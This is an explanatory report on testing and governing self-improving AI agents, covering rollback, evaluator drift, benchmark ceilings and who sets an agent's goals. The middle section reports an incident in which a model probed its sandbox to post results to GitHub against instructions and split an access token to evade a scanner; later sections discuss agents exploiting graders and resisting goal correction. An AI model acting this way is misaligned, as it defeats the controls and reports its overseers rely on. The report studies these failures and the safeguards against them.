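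Undoing a change is harder once other changes have followed it. Suppose version 12 introduced a fault, and the company discovers it at version 15. Returning to version 11 also discards three later improvements. Removing only the faulty change keeps them, but the result is a combination the company has not tested, which should pass the gate like any other candidate. Version 11 may not be safe either if the products or the language model have changed since.

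Restoring the earlier version of an agent doesn't undo what the faulty version did. The refunds have gone out, and customers have read the wrong answers. If the faulty version wrote notes to memory, they will mislead the restored version until someone removes them. An agent that can take irreversible actions therefore needs limits on those actions during a release, such as a daily cap on refunds, as well as a way to roll back.

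### Validating first or adapting in use

Amazon Web Services (AWS) tells customers not to let agents change themselves while in service, because live feedback is noisy and a bad automatic update can reach every running copy of the agent. *AGENTREL05-BP02 Facilitate reliable adaptation through evaluation-driven improvement cycles* instead recommends collecting feedback on every tool call, task and session, using it to design changes offline, testing those changes and then releasing them gradually. AWS also recommends alarms on the feedback system, because a broken system looks the same as one receiving no complaints.

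The Self-Healing Harness goes against this advice by letting a provisional rule influence the agent's work before the gate accepts or rejects it. A rule written in one turn can then help in the next, which isn't possible with an offline process. But the forward trial is also an experiment on whoever is using the agent.

Salesforce's *Toward Self-Improving Agents* argues for learning continuously from live traffic. In its illustrative comparison, a company that does this looks far better after three months than one that doesn't, but the result wasn't measured, and Salesforce sells such agents. The process the paper describes is closer to AWS's than its tone suggests. The system tests proposed changes in simulation, keeps every confirmed fix as a regression test, records each version and can ask a person for approval. The paper also recommends checking the evaluators for drift.

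Neither company publishes data comparing the two approaches. The offline approach seems the better default for most changes, because few improvements are too urgent to wait for a replay. Adapting in use is easier to defend when a rule expires at the end of the session, or when staff could reverse anything the agent can do.

Offline tests can still miss behaviour that appears only in long, real tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes this problem in a model that works on its own for long periods. The model wasn't rewriting itself, but the company faced the same gap between testing and use.

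In one case, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, but the instructions for the public contest it was working on were to post them on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then posted the results to GitHub. In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using an access token, so it split the token in two and reassembled it later. Each step could look acceptable by itself.

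OpenAI paused internal access, turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions for longer. It also added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session until the user reviews it. The company then replayed some situations where the model had misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and that the ones they missed were minor. It has since restored limited access.

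The account contains no counts, and OpenAI judged the severity itself. A replay also doesn't always lead the model to repeat its original behavior. The incidents that shaped the safeguards probably overlap with those in the replay. If so, the result resembles a score on development tasks. A developer could avoid this by setting aside some incidents while building the safeguards, then replaying only those to test the safeguards.

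## Changing the test or the target as the agent changes

The replays and alarms in the previous section measure an agent against a fixed standard. An agent that keeps improving may outgrow that standard, and the company using the agent may start to want something else from it.

### When a test stops being informative

Suppose the support agent now gets 192 of 200 held-out tickets right. A candidate can get at most eight more right, or fewer if some of the remaining eight have wrong expected answers. The test would still reveal a serious decline, but it can't distinguish a slightly better agent from a much better one.

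METR has a similar problem with its time horizons, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with the current tasks. To estimate a horizon, METR works out how long each task takes a human expert, fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from that time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. The suite has about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, according to a March note by METR (2026).

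A simple curve of this kind is

P(t) = h / (h + t)

where P(t) is the chance of completing a task that takes a person t hours, and h is the horizon. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (2026) counts 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Suppose they all took 16 hours and a model completed 21 of them. Its success rate of 68% would imply a horizon of about 34 hours. But with only 31 tasks, the 95% interval for that rate runs from 51% to 84%, which corresponds to horizons from 17 to 85 hours.

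METR's own calculation uses all the tasks, but when a model passes nearly all the short ones, those results give little information about where the curve crosses 50%. METR also found that other reasonable choices of curve lower recent models' horizons by up to 35%. According to a note by METR (2026) on the measure's limitations, comparisons between models are somewhat more precise because models tend to do well or badly on the same tasks.

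A fixed AI grader can also have a ceiling. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) let an agent that writes research papers improve against a fixed AI reviewer. By the end, the reviewer accepted all 75 of the agent's validation papers, although it matched the known verdicts on only 78% of a separate set of human-written papers. Further search against this reviewer could not have improved the agent's score.

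A test can also miss new abilities. METR's horizons come mostly from software and research tasks, and they were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that involve operating a computer by sight. A fixed test may even penalise a new ability. Suppose the old support agent had to pass address changes to staff, and the expected answers require this. If the agent gains a tool for changing addresses itself, the test will mark its correct work as wrong.

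The users' needs may also change. If the shop starts to offer exchanges instead of refunds, the expected answers are out of date, and adding more old tickets makes the test worse. Harder tasks help when an agent has reached the maximum score, and new kinds of task help when it has gained an ability, but when users' needs change, someone has to revise the target.

Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, argue that fixed, human-designed improvement loops fit agents less and less well as the agents and their tasks change. They conclude that the test must also adapt to keep distinguishing better agents from worse ones.

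### Keeping scores comparable

Suppose the company replaces its 500 held-out tickets and changes its agent in the same month, and the score rises from 70% to 75%. The company then runs the old agent on the new tickets and the new agent on the old tickets.

| | Old test | New test |
|--|--|--|
| Old agent | 70% | 74% |
| New agent | 71% | 75% |

The old agent gains four points just from the change of test, so four of the five points came from easier tickets. The new agent is only one point better on the same tickets:

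75 − 70 = (74 − 70) + (75 − 74)

Even that point may be luck, because if the two agents get different results on 10% of the 500 tickets, the standard error of the difference is 1.4 points.

Scoring the new agent on the old test is a useful check. Here, the agent gained one point on that test too. If it had scored 78% on the old test, it would have gained eight points there but only one on the new test. The difference might mean that the agent had overfitted to the old tickets, or that the new tickets contained few of the requests that the change improved.

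Sometimes the company can't rerun the old agent, for example because a provider has withdrawn its language model. It can prepare for this by keeping some tickets in both the old and new tests. Suppose the tests share 100 tickets, and the old and new agents each get 70 of them right. If the overall score still rises by five points, the other 400 tickets in the new test are probably easier than the ones they replaced. A hundred tickets give only a rough correction, though, and the gate shouldn't use them to choose between candidates, because repeated selection would inflate scores on them.

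A change of grader needs a separate comparison. The company can store its agent's replies and have both the old and new graders mark them. If the old grader passes 75% of the replies and a stricter new one passes 69%, the six-point fall comes entirely from the change of grader.

When METR enlarged its test suite from 170 tasks to 228, it also changed the software that runs the tests, so it had to separate the effects of the two changes. It attributed the shifts in models' estimated time horizons mainly to the new tasks and random noise, and a relatively small share to the software.

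### Letting the evaluator evolve with the agent

The Red Queen Gödel Machine updates its graders automatically. Its name comes from the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, which holds that species must keep adapting because their competitors do. Like the Darwin Gödel Machine, it keeps an archive of versions and builds new ones from them. Each version contains agents that do tasks, evaluators that grade them and a meta-agent that can edit both. The search runs in periods called epochs:

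1. Freeze the current evaluator, which then grades every agent's work until the epoch ends.
2. Create new agents and new evaluators.
3. At the end of the epoch, score the evaluators on an anchor, a fixed set of examples with known answers.
4. Replace the current evaluator only if a challenger scores higher on the anchor.
5. Delete every score that depended on the replaced evaluator. When the search returns to an old agent, the new evaluator grades its stored work.

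The last step keeps scores comparable. When the researchers left the old scores in place, the ranking of agents barely changed after a new evaluator replaced the old one.

The anchor consists of human-written papers with known accept or reject decisions for paper reviewing, and of grades given by people for mathematical proofs. The system compares evaluators using a cautious estimate of their accuracy, the 5th percentile of a Beta(1 + S, 1 + F) distribution, where S is the number of correct verdicts and F the number of wrong ones. An evaluator that is right on nine of ten examples gets an estimate of about 64%, while one right on 90 of 100 gets about 84%.

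If Q is an evaluator's score on the whole anchor and each estimate is within η of it, then

Q(new) ≥ Q(old) − 2η

If the comparison is full and exact, η is zero and accuracy on the anchor can't fall. If the estimates may be two points off, each replacement could lower accuracy by up to four points, and these losses could add up over several replacements.

### What the evolving evaluators gained

Iacob and colleagues compared their system with a similar search whose evaluators stayed fixed. The table shows how the best agent from each search performed on held-out work.

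| Work | Fixed evaluators | Evolving evaluators |
|--|--|--|
| DeepSWE (software engineering, 28 tasks) | 21 passed (75.0%) | 23 passed (82.1%) |
| Polyglot (programming, 166 tasks) | 116 passed (69.9%) | 119 passed (71.7%) |
| Research papers (share accepted by four AI reviewers) | 21.8% | 40.5% |
| Proofs (mean score out of 7 from two outside graders) | 3.60 | 4.03 |

Each result comes from one run per system, and the coding differences are only two and three tasks, so they could be due to chance. The DeepSWE result is also hard to attribute to the evolving reviewer. The system replaced that reviewer 11 times, but only three times before it created the winning coding agent. The researchers report that every reviewer before the last accepted nearly every patch and gave the search almost no signal. Some of the gain may have come from edits to code that the coder and the reviewer shared.

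The gain in paper writing is much larger. Finding the best writer took about five times as much computation as finding the fixed-evaluator writer, but another writer reached an acceptance rate of 38.8% with about the same computation as the fixed-evaluator writer. One of the four reviewers had evolved in the same system, but the average acceptance rate still rises from 25.7% to 43.7% without it. The remaining reviewers disagree greatly. One accepted 5% of the best writer's papers and another accepted 86%. No human expert judged the papers, so the study shows that the writer became better at satisfying several AI reviewers, but not whether it wrote better papers.

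On proofs, a system designed by people scored 4.08 with the same two graders, about the same as the evolved agent.

### How an agent and its evaluator can drift together

The anchor limits drift only in the kinds of work it contains. Suppose a reviewer judges 84 of 100 anchor papers correctly but tends to accept any paper with a long limitations section. If few of the human-written papers in the anchor have one, the anchor won't expose the fault. The writer can then get more papers accepted by adding such sections, while the reviewer's anchor score stays at 84%.

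Iacob and colleagues found a real bias of this sort. The reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search accepted AI-written papers at 1.4 to 1.9 times the rate at which it accepted human-written ones. They responded by collecting the AI-written papers that a replaced reviewer had accepted and rewarding later reviewers for rejecting them. A challenger's score became

Q = p₊/2 + p₋/4 + r/4

where p₊ is the share of acceptable anchor papers it accepts, p₋ is the share of unacceptable ones it rejects, and r is the share of the collected AI papers it rejects.

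The resulting reviewer accepted 32% of the human-written papers and 29% to 31% of the AI-written ones. Its accuracy on human-written papers was 80%, compared with 88% for the reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search. Iacob and colleagues treat the similar acceptance rates as evidence that the bias is gone. This conclusion holds only if the AI-written papers were about as good as the human-written ones, which nobody checked. The formula also counts every rejection of a collected AI paper as correct, even if the paper was good.

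The researchers acknowledge that a weak or biased anchor lets evaluators drift, and that a good one limits them to what it can measure. In a separate account of the project, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues suggest adding objectives while keeping the anchor as a guardrail. Each added objective needs its own justification, since the anchor can't show whether that objective is right.

Another system, Double Ratchet, gives more direct evidence that an anchor matters. In *Who Grades the Grader?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) evolve the agent's skills together with a metric made of small fault detectors. They fit the metric to ten reference items and check it against a separate set that the search never reads. When they removed the safeguards based on these items, the metric became a detector that measured nothing useful.

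With the safeguards, the system's held-out gain was 88% to 110% of the gain the same agent made with the true answers or the best available rubric. But the agent still learned to exploit the metric for written reports, and an independent judge had to catch it. A ten-item set is also very small, so a metric that agrees with all ten randomly chosen items could still be wrong about a quarter of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05).

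### An agent's score and its descendants' scores

The choice of target also depends on whether a developer wants a good agent now or a good starting point for later ones. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested how well an agent's benchmark score predicts the best score among its descendants. They examined the measures that two earlier systems, the Darwin Gödel Machine and the one by Robeyns and colleagues, use to choose which agents to build on. On two coding benchmarks, the correlations ranged from 0.27 to 0.44.

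Their alternative pools results from an agent's whole lineage:

lineage score = successes by the agent and its descendants / all their attempts

Suppose every version attempts 20 tasks. Agent X passes 10, and its two children pass 9 and 8, so the lineage score is 27/60, or 45%. Agent Y passes 9, but its children pass 11 and 12, for a lineage score of 32/60, or 53%. A search guided by individual scores would build on X, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine would favour Y.

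The correlation between lineage score and the best descendant's score was 0.78 on one benchmark and 0.63 on the other, with agents weighted by the number of evaluations behind each prediction. To avoid circularity, the researchers left the branch containing the best descendant out of the lineage score. Part of the lineage score's advantage may still come from having more data, because it averages many more attempts. A score from only a few tasks is noisy and would correlate weakly with almost anything. The low correlations for such scores therefore don't establish that skill at coding and the potential to produce better agents are very different.

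The search did slightly better than competing methods. On 60 software tasks, it raised the number of passes from 24 to 34, while the Darwin Gödel Machine reached 32 and took more than twice the computing time. A longer search on 500 tasks produced an agent that passed 83 of 207 unseen tasks. The starting agent passed 72, and a leading agent designed by people passed 82 with the same language model as the new agent.

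A gate that decides whether to install a new candidate can't use a lineage score, because the candidate has no descendants yet. The researchers' theoretical case for lineage scores also assumes that only the final agent matters and that every test is repeatable. These assumptions fit a search in a sandbox, but once customers use a version, its present performance also matters. The developer then needs one target for choosing which versions to build on and another for choosing which to release.

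### Whether the agent may revise its own target

So far, people have decided what counts as success, even where the system could replace its graders. An agent that can edit its own code could in principle edit its goal too. Everitt, Filan, Daswani and Hutter (2016) analysed this possibility in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. They asked what a perfectly rational agent would do if it could rewrite its utility function, and found that the answer depends on how it values the future:

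- If it judges the future by the goal it will hold then, it has a reason to adopt a goal that everything satisfies.
- If it judges by its present goal but ignores how a new goal would change its behaviour, it sees no harm in the rewrite and may make it anyway.
- If it judges by its present goal and accounts for the change in behaviour, it won't make a rewrite that leads it to act against that goal.

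Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless only in the last case. In simplified form, let u be the present goal and u′ the proposed one, and let o and o′ be the outcomes without and with the change. An agent that judges by its future goal makes the change if u′(o′) > u(o), while one that judges by its present goal does so only if u(o′) > u(o).

A gate faces the same choice when a candidate comes with a new metric. Suppose that, of the two support agents from earlier, version B is in use, and 71% of tickets are closed by it and stay closed. A proposer suggests switching to version A and counting all closed tickets, including those that are later reopened. The gate would accept A under the new metric, where it scores 90%, but reject it under the present one, where it scores 63%.

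Using the current metric prevents the agent from passing by lowering the standard, but it also preserves any fault in that standard. Suppose the company learns that many customers give up without reopening their tickets, and starts asking them whether their problem is solved. A candidate that satisfies more customers may have more tickets reopened, because fewer people give up, and so score worse on the old metric. The company can't use either metric to decide which of them better represents what it wants.

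That is the main reason to leave the decision with people. They can ask customers, look at cases that neither metric covers, and be held accountable for the choice. People are inconsistent too, and often revise their criteria while grading, but their revisions don't automatically make the agent's work look better. An agent that is committed to its current goal would also have a reason to resist correction, so people need a way to change the goal without the agent's approval.

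The main argument on the other side is that people are slow. Liu and van der Schaar argue that constant human oversight would become a bottleneck, and that agents should do more of the planning and evaluating of their own learning. They cite Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, which did better when it chose its own learning tasks than when it followed a curriculum designed by experts. But choosing what to practise is different from choosing what counts as success. Liu and van der Schaar also warn that an agent left entirely to set its own goals could become misaligned with human values or stuck in unproductive loops. They suggest one arrangement in which people set the objectives and constraints and the agent manages its learning within them.

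The agent can still help revise the target. It can report cases where the metric seems wrong and suggest new tests, and people can decide whether to adopt them. A company could let the agent add tests without asking, as long as every old test keeps its own minimum score. If all the tests count towards one average, the agent could raise that average by adding easy ones.

### When the measured system supplies the rater

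A measure is hard to interpret when the rater belongs to the system being measured. Suppose an AI company wants to track what share of its research its models lead, and has one of those models rate each piece of work. By these ratings, the share rises from 5% in February to 20% in August.

The rating model might overestimate the models' part in the work, much as the AI reviewer in the Red Queen experiments favoured AI-written papers. If the company switched to a newer rating model between February and August, part of the rise could also come from the newer model applying a looser definition of "lead".

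The company could check for such a change by having a single model rate the work from both months. If that model overrates how much models contributed in both months, the comparison won't reveal it, so people would also need to rate a random sample without seeing the model's ratings. If they rated 400 pieces of work from August and also got 20%, the margin of sampling error would be about four points either way.
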